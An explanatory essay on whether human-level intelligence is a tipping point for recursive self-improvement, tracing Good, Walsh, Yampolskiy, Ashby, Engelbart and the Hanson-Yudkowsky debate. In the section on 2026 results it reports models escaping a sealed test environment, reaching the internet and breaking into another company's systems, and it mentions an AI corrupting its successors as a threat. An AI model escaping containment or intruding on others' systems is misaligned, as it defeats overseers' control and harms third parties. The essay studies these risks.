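# Are humans a tipping point for self-improving AI? The step from designing intelligence to designing intelligence that improves itself

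## The idea of a machine that designs better machines

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to make better AI, which is then better at making the next AI. If the process ran far and fast enough, it would produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from about human ability to far beyond it. The British statistician Irving John Good worked out the basic argument between 1959 and 1965, when computers could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. Humans can evidently design machines with some intelligence, and the argument raises the question of whether they can design one that starts this process.

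### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

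This argument has a small gap. It shows that a machine that designs better than people can improve on people's other products, but not that it can improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled the gap by adding the premise that people designed the first machine. That machine is therefore one of the things people can make, and a designer that can improve on the best of those things can improve on it too. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, which is more intelligent than the first and therefore a better designer, so it can improve on anything the first could design, including itself. The chain continues as long as a more intelligent machine is also a better designer. The argument does not specify how much better each machine is than the last.

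Good's argument also needs a first machine, and he starts from one that is already above human level. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that beats people at everything, including designing machines, so he doesn't have to argue separately that it would be a good designer. A brilliant machine that designed machines poorly would not count as ultraintelligent. But the argument applies only once people have built a machine that meets this definition.

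Good said little about how they would do that. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no derivation for the factor of two. His essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gave a longer account. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this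 would happen by 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

The date was wrong. That doesn't affect the logic, but it suggests how much he took for granted about where the first machine would come from. An earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), set an even lower bar, with the explosion beginning once a machine is merely "good enough" to design a better one. This leaves open what the machine must be good enough at, and whether people could get it there. Some hold that humans have already crossed the decisive threshold, because they alone build tools that extend their own thinking. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that designing an intelligent machine is different from designing one that starts runaway self-improvement.

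### What the terms cover

Recursive self-improvement has already begun under a wide definition of the term, but not under a narrow one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts cases where humans still do almost all the work, where the AI builds an entirely new system instead of editing its own files, and where the gains soon fizzle out. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), an account of its own progress, the AI company Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says it is "not there yet".

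*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group of AI researchers and safety specialists that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon found that it had to define the term. One question was whether it counts if people still carry out some of the steps while AI speeds up the whole process, which Conitzer notes already seems true today. Another was whether it counts if the AI does everything and people only supply hardware and approve its proposals.

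The wide sense is more useful for locating a threshold because it does not decide in advance how much people must have stopped doing. It does need one restriction, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states as the condition that improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. A company does not meet this condition just by handing more and more of its work to AI. Self-improvement also does not require a single "self". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, and the AI that comes out may be a different system from the one that went in.

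One possible result of the process is an "intelligence explosion", which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that squeezes years of advances into months or less. Researchers disagree about whether to expect one. Many reject the notion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). But 53 percent of respondents put the chance at one half or more in a large 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

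Human-level AI is AI about as able as a person across intellectual work, but the definition depends on which person is meant. Chalmers sets one mark at the average human and a higher one at the most intelligent human. He defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The choice of mark matters a great deal for Good's argument, because a machine could match the average person at everything and still contribute almost nothing to the design of its successor. The average person has never designed an AI system and would not know how to start. Even the best expert works within a research community whose joint results no single member could have produced.

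### Task ability, design ability and improvement ability

Chalmers's version of the argument assumes, as he acknowledges, that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. "Intelligence" covers at least three abilities that matter here, and chess is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

Task ability is how well a system does a given kind of intellectual work, such as playing chess. The best chess programs have been better than any human player for many years. Hastings-Woodhouse dates computers overtaking humans at chess to 1997, with IBM's computer Deep Blue.

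Design ability is how good an AI system a human or machine can produce. An average chess player can write a program that beats the world champion, so the ability to design a strong chess program depends little on how well the designer plays. The winning program, however, cannot write even a weak chess program.

Improvement ability is how well a system can raise design ability, either its own or its successor's. In the chess example, the person who invents a better way of writing chess programs, such as having them learn from games against themselves, has this ability. Everyone who adopts the invention then writes stronger programs.

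For decades, people have made machines that outperform them at particular tasks. This has not led to runaway self-improvement, because all the design ability stayed with people. Even a machine that outperformed people at a thousand tasks would not lead to it if designing AI were not one of them.

The line between design ability and improvement ability is harder to see, and a little notation helps. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, write one round of improvement as

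Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the thing being improved, Φ is the feedback on how well it does, and I is the "improver", meaning whatever proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. The subscript k counts the rounds. In the chess case, X is the program, Φ is the record of its test games, and I is the programmer together with her methods. She may produce a stronger program every year without any change in I. The process becomes fully recursive only when I itself changes and the next round uses the changed version. Liu and colleagues stress that a steady run of better systems does not establish this, because a fixed update strategy can also produce such a run.

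*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with defining recursive self-improvement in the 2000s as growth in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance at tasks. Good had described a similar idea in 1959. He wrote that an organisation learns if it modifies its procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method for modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, "of type II", and an organisation that improves this method shows learning of type II, and so on. He did not use this distinction when he described the explosion at the end of the same lecture, where he said only that the machine designs "an even better machine".

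In a small trial, Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch with the computing resources at hand. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements it tried a range of them, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that made it. Conitzer attributes this largely to scale, since an ordinary user gets very little computing power, so the trial does not show what the same system would do with a company's data centres. It does show that an AI can make another AI, but Good's chain can start only if the product is better than its maker, and better at design in particular.

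Good's ultraintelligent machine meets that demand by definition. A machine that people actually build has to meet it in fact.

### Why the answer matters

People have much more time to notice and correct mistakes if the gains from self-improvement shrink with each round than if they grow. If each round brings half the gain of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, and people always deal with systems fairly close to the ones they know. If each round instead brings 50% more gain than the one before, the tenth round alone brings about 38 times the first gain. If the rounds are also short, what people learned by studying earlier systems soon reveals little about the current ones.

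Good worried from the start that people would have little time to adapt to very good machines. He expected no artificial brain to be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", so the transition from having no very good machines to having a great many would be very short. He therefore welcomed work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition. His expectation has proved at least partly too pessimistic, since people have had useful AI systems for years without runaway self-improvement and have learned a good deal from their faults.

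Ord points out that a runaway, by making the jumps in capability from one release to the next larger, would take away the chance to learn from the ill effects of AI of intermediate power. A single AI with aims contrary to its developers' could also deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. Self-improvement would probably speed up the development of capabilities more than it sped up safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's understanding. Chan and colleagues illustrate this mismatch with viruses and vaccines. AI could accelerate the design of both, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time. They also expect that people who take less part in AI research will lose some of the expertise they need to find and fix problems in it.

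A self-improvement loop that fades is not necessarily safe. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but that a stall would give societies the most time of the futures it describes. Even then, it expects major changes from the abilities AI already has. For example, one of its models found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in a few weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks AI more capable than people could threaten human survival whether or not it arose through rapid self-improvement. Slower progress would give people a chance to intervene along the way, and some safeguards that would work in that case might be useless if progress were sudden.

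Conitzer reports that by November 2026, start-ups such as Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence had made recursive self-improvement their business and the leading AI companies were starting to pursue it, while many of the people involved voiced alarm. He finds it unclear how far AI's impressive record in mathematics, programming and research supports the idea that a system could create a significantly more capable successor on its own. The process might stop after producing somewhat better AI, or it might take off, and he thinks nobody yet has a clear framework for what would follow if it did.

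## The claim that human intelligence is a special threshold

Many accounts of an intelligence explosion treat human intelligence as a tipping point, beyond which each improvement leads to another at least as large, so that gains grow instead of dying out. Toby Walsh, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, thinks they have no good reason to. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he gave six arguments against the technological singularity. He defines this as the point at which people build a machine that can redesign itself to become more intelligent, and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially and soon exceeds theirs by orders of magnitude. One argument, which he calls "anthropocentric", concerns the special place of humans. Walsh kept its wording when he revised the paper in 2017.

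### The argument in four premises

Walsh illustrates the view he rejects by citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2002) that human-level AI "leads quickly to greater-than-human-level artificial intelligence". Bostrom expected machines and people to be roughly equal only briefly before people could no longer compete intellectually. The physicist Stephen Hawking similarly told the BBC in December 2014 that AI would redesign itself ever faster and that humans could not keep up because of their slow biological evolution.

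Neither statement explains why the runaway should begin at human level, rather than somewhere below or above it. Walsh reports an explanation that he attributes to proponents of the singularity in general, without naming any of them. It has four premises:

1. Only humans build artefacts that amplify their intellect.
2. So humans can design new intelligence.
3. The intelligence they design will be enough to start an explosion.
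4. Slow reproduction and evolution will not hold it back.

The conclusion is that human intelligence is a tipping point. An intellect-amplifying artefact is something made, such as writing, notation or a computer, that lets a person or group solve problems they otherwise could not. Some animals use tools, but none keeps accounts or draws diagrams, so premise 1 is at least roughly true. Premise 4 removes one obstacle to a runaway but gives no reason to think one would start.

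Walsh adds premise 3 to the proponents' explanation himself, as an assumption they need but have not stated. He is right that they need it. Without it, the argument shows only that humans can design some kind of intelligence and that this intelligence will not have to breed.

The argument also concerns a different threshold from Bostrom's. Bostrom describes what happens once machines reach human level, while the four premises are about what humans are able to start at their own level. The two claims can be connected, because if human-level intelligence is enough to design new intelligence, a machine at human level could do it too. But this holds only if the machine is as good at designing AI as the people who actually do it.

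### Whether the argument is circular

Walsh objects that the argument "supposes its conclusion" because its proponents assume that people are intelligent enough to start a singularity, which is what they set out to prove.

An argument is strictly circular if one of its premises restates the conclusion, or if the only reason to believe a premise is the conclusion itself. One of two ways to read premise 3 is as a flat prediction that people will design an intelligence that starts an explosion, which restates the conclusion. Anyone who accepted that prediction would not need premises 1 and 2, so on this reading Walsh is right that the argument is circular.

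Premise 3 can also be read as saying that if people design new intelligence, it will be enough to start an explosion. This does not restate the conclusion, because a person could accept it and still reject the conclusion if they doubt that people will ever design a machine of the required kind. There could also be independent reasons to believe it. Good's argument, with the step that Chalmers added, tries to give some without relying on anything special about humans. On this reading, the argument from premise 3 is not circular, but it gives no support for its one controversial premise.

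The second reading is fairer to the people Walsh criticises. It also fits his later statement that people may or may not be intelligent enough to design such a machine and that it is "far from inevitable". Here he questions whether premise 3 is true, which he would not need to do if the argument were simply circular. The distinction matters because new evidence can support a premise that so far lacks support, but it cannot fix a circular argument.

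For comparison, starting a nuclear chain reaction takes more than the ability to split nuclei. Each split must also cause at least one more. This did not happen with lithium as physicists split it in 1932, but it does happen with uranium under the right conditions. Physicists had to learn this by experiment, because they could not have inferred it from the fact that only humans can split nuclei on purpose.

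### Three gaps

Premise 3 covers a long distance, and Walsh's objections fall at three different places along it.

The first gap lies between tools and human-level AI. An abacus helps a merchant add, but it does nothing on its own, so people who can make aids to thought can't necessarily make something that thinks. The phrase "new intelligence" makes this gap easy to miss because it can mean very different things. If a chess program counts, premise 2 has been true for decades. But premise 3 is believable only if "new intelligence" means something much more general, and premise 1 doesn't show that people can build that.

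Bostrom expected machines to quickly cross the second gap, between human-level and superhuman AI. One reason to agree with him is that the method that produced human-level AI might keep working with more data and computing power. Walsh observes, however, that learning algorithms often level off at a task, and that no amount of adjustment then seems to improve them. He also describes a slow route to superhuman AI, in which people "program much of this painfully" themselves. The machines would then have contributed little to making it.

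The third gap is between superhuman AI and runaway self-improvement. Walsh writes that even if people can design superhuman AI, that may not be enough to set off a singularity. His separate "meta-intelligence" argument, which rests on the difference between the ability to perform tasks and the ability to improve, also bears on this gap. A superhuman system's improvements might also shrink with each round.

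It is unclear what would count as crossing the third gap. Walsh points out that "singularity" suggests a function such as 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1, but many proponents claim only exponential growth, as in 2ᵗ, which is finite at every moment. He adds that exponential growth depends on the scale of measurement, since the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line. Ord shows that growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite at a particular time. He finds that growth of the 1/(1 − t) kind is harder to achieve than recent economics-based models had suggested. So a person can expect a very fast runaway without expecting a mathematical singularity.

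Walsh thinks some of the three gaps are harder to cross than others. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and said that many of his colleagues did too. He also conceded that his argument "doesn't preclude there being some level of intelligence which is a tipping point", but denied that anyone had shown this to be the human level. His main disagreement with the proponents is therefore about the third gap.

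### Why human level in particular

Walsh also argues from history against giving human intelligence a special role. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, and Darwin showed that humans differ little from apes. Walsh expects people to learn from AI that human intelligence is "nothing special" either.

The history of astronomy is a fair warning against assuming that humans matter because they are human, but it is weak evidence about a threshold. A tipping point, if there is one, has to lie somewhere, and the history of astronomy gives no information about where. A threshold also doesn't require a large difference between the creatures on either side of it, since humans may differ little from apes and yet only humans have built computers.

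The historical point also gives some support to the Bostrom statement that Walsh quotes. Walsh describes human intelligence as one point, or better a probability distribution, on a wide spectrum that runs from the cockroach through the mouse to the human. If nothing special happens at the human part of this spectrum, there is no reason to expect machines moving up it to stop there. If that part is also narrow, they will soon pass it. Bostrom's short period of rough equality would then follow from human intelligence being ordinary. But this would not show that progress speeds up after machines pass humans, which is the claim that needs a tipping point.

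Walsh also points out that proponents do not specify which human level a machine must exceed. They might mean average intelligence, or that of the smartest human ever. This vagueness makes the claim hard to test, though it doesn't prove that there is no threshold. If an AI system outperformed the average person at everything and no runaway self-improvement followed, a proponent could say that the real threshold was the best expert. If the system then outperformed the best expert, the proponent could say that it had to outperform a whole research community. To make the claim testable, proponents would have to specify in advance both the human level and the kind of work on which people and machines are to be compared.

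### The reply from the Church-Turing thesis

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, raised objections much like Walsh's a year before Walsh did, but he thinks a singularity is more likely than not. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he answers Walsh's six arguments one by one. In response to the anthropocentric argument, he says that some experts consider human-level intelligence special because of the Church-Turing thesis, not because of human vanity.

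In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. A finite table of rules determines what it does at each step. According to the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, Turing machines can compute exactly those functions on the natural numbers that a person could compute by following rules, given unlimited time and paper. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can do the work of any other Turing machine if someone writes that machine's rules on their tape.

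Yampolskiy concludes that human-level intelligence is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which he calls "a very special machine in terms of its capabilities". This would explain why the threshold should lie at human level. A universal machine can compute everything that any Turing machine can, while a non-universal one can compute only some of those functions. Yampolskiy notes that the equivalence assumes infinite resources and that researchers still debate whether the thesis is provable.

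Even if the thesis is true, it does not establish premise 3, because it concerns which functions a person or machine could eventually compute, not how long they would take. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person who examined one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to match one second of its work. The two are equals by the standard of the thesis, but a difference in speed this large would largely determine the outcome of a process of designing one system after another.

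The thesis also leaves out skill at design. It describes a person following rules that somebody else has provided, which takes patience but no ingenuity. Designing an AI system means finding rules that nobody has written down yet, and a clerk who can carry out any program correctly may still be unable to write a good one.

Finally, universality is common and easy to achieve. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. With a large enough grid, the game can compute anything a Turing machine can. Apart from their limited memory, the general-purpose computers of the late 1940s were universal too. If universality were the tipping point, runaway self-improvement should have begun with those computers.

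Part of Yampolskiy's reply still holds. If a program for superhuman intelligence exists, any universal computer with enough memory could run it, however slowly. So the first two gaps don't limit what computers can do in principle. People lack the right program and enough computing power to run it at a useful speed, and the Church-Turing thesis doesn't show whether they are clever enough to find the program.

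Yampolskiy had earlier doubted that human-level intelligence is enough. In a 2015 paper, which he quotes in his reply, he wrote that nobody knows the minimum intelligence needed to begin recursive self-improvement. It might be about human level, and he could not rule out a lower level. But he also noted that human programmers have access to their own "source code", their DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. An AI might therefore have to be well above human level before it could understand itself.

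The comparison with DNA is imperfect, because people can test a change to a program in minutes but need decades to test one to a human genome. Yampolskiy lists easily edited code among an AI's advantages. Still, his DNA example counts against his later appeal to the Church-Turing thesis. Humans have been universal in Turing's sense for as long as they have been able to follow rules, but this has not enabled them to redesign their own minds.

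### How Walsh has restated his view

Walsh returned to the tipping point in his book *2062*, published in 2018 according to Dege's *Artificial intelligence* (2019). In an excerpt on Scroll.in, he says there is "no logical reason" why a machine smarter than people must be able to build one smarter still, and he no longer accuses the proponents of assuming their conclusion. The new objection is clearer because it leaves aside whether people can build the first machine and addresses the third gap directly.

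In the book, Walsh adds an argument that any tipping point lies at or above human level. If it were lower, people could probably simulate a machine at that level, use the simulation to build a smarter machine, and so start the process today, but this has not happened. The tipping point might lie far above human level, in which case people might not be smart enough to build the machine needed.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because being more intelligent than a mouse does not enable a person to simulate one. Walsh may mean only that people could do any design work that a less intelligent machine could do. But software can work without rest, and its owners can run as many copies as their computers will hold, so a large number of mediocre machine designers might achieve something that people have not. The words "at or above" are also a problem. If the tipping point were exactly at human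 level, people would meet the condition themselves, and by Walsh's reasoning the process should already have started.

Walsh's more recent statements put less weight on runaway intelligence. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) considers it reasonable to suppose that AI will match and probably exceed human intelligence within the lifetime of today's children, and perhaps sooner. He doesn't worry much about this, because he thinks intelligent people overrate intelligence and the real danger is power. A very capable AI would have to operate within existing power structures and compete with other AIs. If so, even runaway growth in its intelligence might not lead to similar growth in its influence.

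Reviewing Walsh's *God AI* (2026) for The Point (2026), Bill Browne reports that Walsh gives several reasons why human-level and superhuman AI might be out of reach, but still expects AI smarter than people, probably within this lifetime. One of the reasons is an analogy. Bees are intelligent in their way, but nobody imagines that they could create something more intelligent than a bee, so why should humans be able to surpass themselves? The analogy applies to the first two gaps, but it leaves out the difference from which the four-premise argument starts. People have designed many intelligent machines, some of them better than any person at a particular task, while bees have designed none.

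In 2016 Walsh called self-redesign with exponential growth improbable. Later texts about him and his book are poor evidence that he has changed his mind, although the book's publicity makes it sound as if he has. An announcement of a library talk, The Weekly Times' *Author’s platform* (2026), refers to what happens "when AI hits the singularity". The publisher's description in NetGalley's *God AI* (2026) calls the singularity a "very real possibility", but defines it as the point where AI development outpaces people's capacity to control it. UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity*, an account of a talk he gave in 2025, uses the word for the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. AI could reach either point without such runaway growth.

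### Which gaps the results of 2026 have narrowed

The first gap has narrowed the most. In *2062* Walsh thought computers would take at least half a century, and possibly a century or more, to match humans. By August 2026 he was using AI to survey scientific literature and help with proofs, he told the Walsroder Zeitung in *KI-Experte Toby Walsh* (2026). He compared a scientist who does without AI to an astronomer who does without the largest telescope. AI has also done unwanted work that few people have the skill to do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during a security evaluation, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

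The second gap has narrowed field by field. Machines passed the best humans at chess long ago, and AI now has a track record in mathematics and programming that Conitzer finds impressive. This pattern fits Walsh's description of intelligence as many abilities better than it fits the idea of a single threshold that machines cross all at once. AI may therefore become superhuman at designing AI before or after it becomes superhuman at most other things, and only its ability to design AI bears directly on premise 3.

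The evidence on the third gap is harder to interpret. The Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* (정, 2026) gives figures from a joint paper by 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At Anthropic, AI wrote less than 10 percent of the code that developers approved in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development tasks that AI finished with people only supervising rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The researchers think that within two years AI could do most of even the complex projects that take people months.

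These figures show that AI now helps make AI, whereas Walsh's telescope does not help make telescopes. They do not measure how much a better model adds to the next improvement, which a runaway depends on. AI could take over all of the work and speed it up once, and progress might then continue at a new, steady pace. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 22 researchers claim only that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, which is weaker than Premise 3's claim that it will.

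Some public statements go further than the researchers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney disagreed. According to the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), a singularity needs both machine intelligence above the human level and a process that feeds back into itself, and AI cannot yet make itself smarter. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) accept that models help to improve the components around them. But a smarter model still needs a new training run, for which people have to select the data and provide the chips.

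## What tools that amplify the intellect show

Premise 1 of the four-premise argument is that only humans build artefacts that amplify their intellect, and premise 2 infers from it that humans can design new intelligence. Whether this follows depends on what amplifying an intellect involves and how much an amplified intellect helps in building the next tool. Two proposals from the early decades of computing dealt with these questions in detail. One described a machine that would solve problems too hard for its makers, and the other led to a team that spent years using its own tools to build better ones.

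### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) compared amplifying intelligence to amplifying muscle power. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves for jobs beyond human strength, but the advance came from James Watt's steam engine, which gave people power from outside their bodies. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower available, while his muscles supply about a tenth of one. Ashby calculated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. An IQ that high is meaningless because IQ ranks people against one another, but the mechanism he proposed is still worth examining.

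Ashby argued that producing answers is easy, because any random process that runs long enough produces all of them. He coded the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 as 73 binary digits and calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce this sequence more than 100,000 times a second. A child might doodle the same equation, but would be just as likely to doodle one in which the sum equals 2. As the child learns mathematics, they produce less and select more. If solving a problem consists of selection, then amplifying intelligence means getting more selection out of a process than a person puts in.

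He illustrated this with a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. That choice leads his secretary to find Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a much larger selection of 15.6 bits.

A machine could take the secretary's place. Its designer specifies the conditions a solution must meet, and the machine tries random possibilities until it finds one that meets them. Ashby had already built a small device of this kind, the homeostat. Its four units kept changing their settings, drawn from about 300,000 random combinations, until four needles came to rest at the centre. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which combinations would work.

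A problem with a thousand parts, each with a hundred possible settings, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for any machine to try. But if the machine can find the right setting for each part separately, it has only 100,000 settings to try, which takes little more than a day at one a second. Ashby hoped that many social and economic problems could be split up this way, but he claimed only that his method might work on them.

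Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) explains that an amplifier draws on an outside supply. The energy that lifts a crane's load comes from the fuel, not from the driver's effort on the control handle. An amplifier of selection likewise needs information from outside. A thermostat that makes 100 one-bit corrections a day makes 36,500 in a year. If building it took 1,000 bits of selection, it performs about 36 times that much selection in a year, but the information about when to heat and when to cool comes from the water's temperature, not from the builder.

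This limits what premise 1 can support. Ashby's measure depends only on how many possibilities a selection rules out, not how hard they are to rule out. Looking up a telephone number counts as 15.6 bits, while picking the better of two ideas for a new kind of AI counts as one bit. People can therefore amplify selection greatly without getting any better at designing AI.

Premise 1 also needs the word "build". Ashby thought that genes amplify too, because they form a brain that grows into something better than they could have specified in detail. The detail they don't specify comes from chance and from the animal's surroundings. He thought it was new that people could now amplify deliberately.

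### Engelbart's programme

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later invented the computer mouse, took up Ashby's phrase for a different purpose. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) explained that he at first rejected "intelligence amplifier" because he wanted to fit people's existing intelligence better to their problems, not to make anyone cleverer. He came to accept the term once he decided that the amplified intelligence belongs to a whole system, made up of a trained person and that person's artefacts, language and methods of work, while the person's native intelligence stays the same.

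Engelbart expected small tools to have wide effects on such a system. He imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that would copy any line of text the writer swept it over, so writers could assemble new drafts from pieces of old ones. Because redrafting would take so little effort, they could put down their thoughts in any order and sort them out later. This would let them manage more complicated ways of working. He also tried the opposite, "de-augmenting" a writer by tying a brick to the pencil.

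On this view, he wrote, "the development of 'artificial intelligence' has been going on for centuries". If a person with a notebook counts as a new intelligence, premise 2 follows from premise 1. But the person still does the hardest part of the work, so this kind of intelligence gives no reason to expect the explosion that premise 3 predicts.

Engelbart planned his research to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve the next ones. He therefore recommended starting with computer programmers, who could work alone on realistic problems and easily check whether their programs ran. Most importantly, the research itself needed a lot of programming, so the researchers would be building tools for themselves. A better system for writing programs would help them write its successor, and so on. In 1962 he called this positive feedback "regenerative". It became known as bootstrapping,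 and he later founded a Bootstrap Institute to pursue it.

Bootstrapping is meant to increase the designers' ability to make improvements, with each round making them better at the next. Engelbart saw no reason why intellectual effectiveness should not improve as much as personal travel had since the days of horses and sailing boats.

### Why the loop did not run away

In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the November 2008 blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about what Engelbart's experience implies for AI.

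Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors for millions to develop a set of tools that help improve one another. The company plans to keep the best improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson accepted that tools do sometimes go through bursts of mutual improvement. But these bursts usually end quickly, and by his count no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

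Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone else he knew to carrying out such a plan. Engelbart never talked of taking over the world, but he understood very early what computer tools would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Even so, the tools don't seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of self-improving AI minds, or a single self-improving AI, to take over the world if nobody should have expected it of Engelbart's team.

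Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive". A word processor makes it easier to move text around, but it doesn't change the brain processes that produce good sentences and arguments. People can't observe those processes, so they easily underestimate how much they contribute. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into using the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had designed for users like himself, and that no software could turn the average user into another Engelbart.

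Another obstacle was that Engelbart's programmers depended on other people's chips, electricity and science, which they could not improve themselves. Yudkowsky pointed out that if a group creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its progress by only half a percent.

Hanson and Yudkowsky gave quite similar explanations. Both thought that a small team depends on an enormous amount of work by other people, but they disagreed about whether an AI would too. Hanson saw no reason why AI would be an exception. Yudkowsky thought an AI would escape this dependence if it could automate more and more of the intellectual work done outside the team.

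Engelbart's case cannot settle that, because nothing in his laboratory could do the designers' thinking for them. It is also a poor test of how far bootstrapping can go, because it is only one case and it ended partly for lack of money. But years before almost everyone else, Engelbart had tools that helped him make better tools. No runaway followed, which is evidence against expecting one merely because some people have such tools.

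### A gain that fades

A small calculation shows how a loop of this kind can keep turning and still get nowhere much. Suppose a tool makes its makers 10 percent more productive, and each gain returns a tenth of itself in the next round. The makers use their 10 percent to build a slightly better tool, which adds 1 percent. That helps them to build another, which adds 0.1 percent, and so on. Adding up the gains gives

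10 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 11.1 percent

After two rounds, the makers have 99 percent of their eventual total gain. If the gains multiply instead of adding, the total is nearly the same, at 11.2 percent. Each gain produces another a tenth as large. This ratio is the loop's reproduction number, and totals of this kind stay finite whenever it is below 1.

Yudkowsky made a similar calculation for an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster without changing what they do. If a compiler applies every speed-up it contains to its own code, it becomes faster once. A second pass finds nothing more, because the faster compiler has the same set of speed-ups. If the compiler normally runs out of time before trying them all, the faster version can try more and gain a little extra speed. A first gain of 20 percent might then grow to 24 percent and then 24.8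 percent, but it would never pass 25 percent.

Hanson found figures like 10 percent hard to believe, and asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that an office worker with modern computers was only 10 percent more productive than one without, "even at the task of creating better computer tools." Yudkowsky answered that office work was the wrong thing to measure, because only the gains that go into making better tools count. A computer may help an office send twice as many letters without contributing anything to the next computer.

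Yudkowsky's answer is right about office work but doesn't fully address the second half of Hanson's question, since toolmakers use computers too. The sum separates the size of the first gain from the share that feeds back into further gains. If the first tool doubles its makers' productivity and each gain still leads to another a tenth its size, the total gain is about 111 percent. Hanson could therefore be right that computers have helped toolmakers a great deal, and Yudkowsky could still be right that the gains shrink with each round.

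### The part that stays the same

The human brain is the part of Engelbart's loop that his tools could not change. Suppose programmers spend half their hours working out what to build and the other half typing, searching and testing. A tool that did the second half instantly would double their output. Further improvements to those tasks would not help, because programmers would already be spending all their hours working out what to build.

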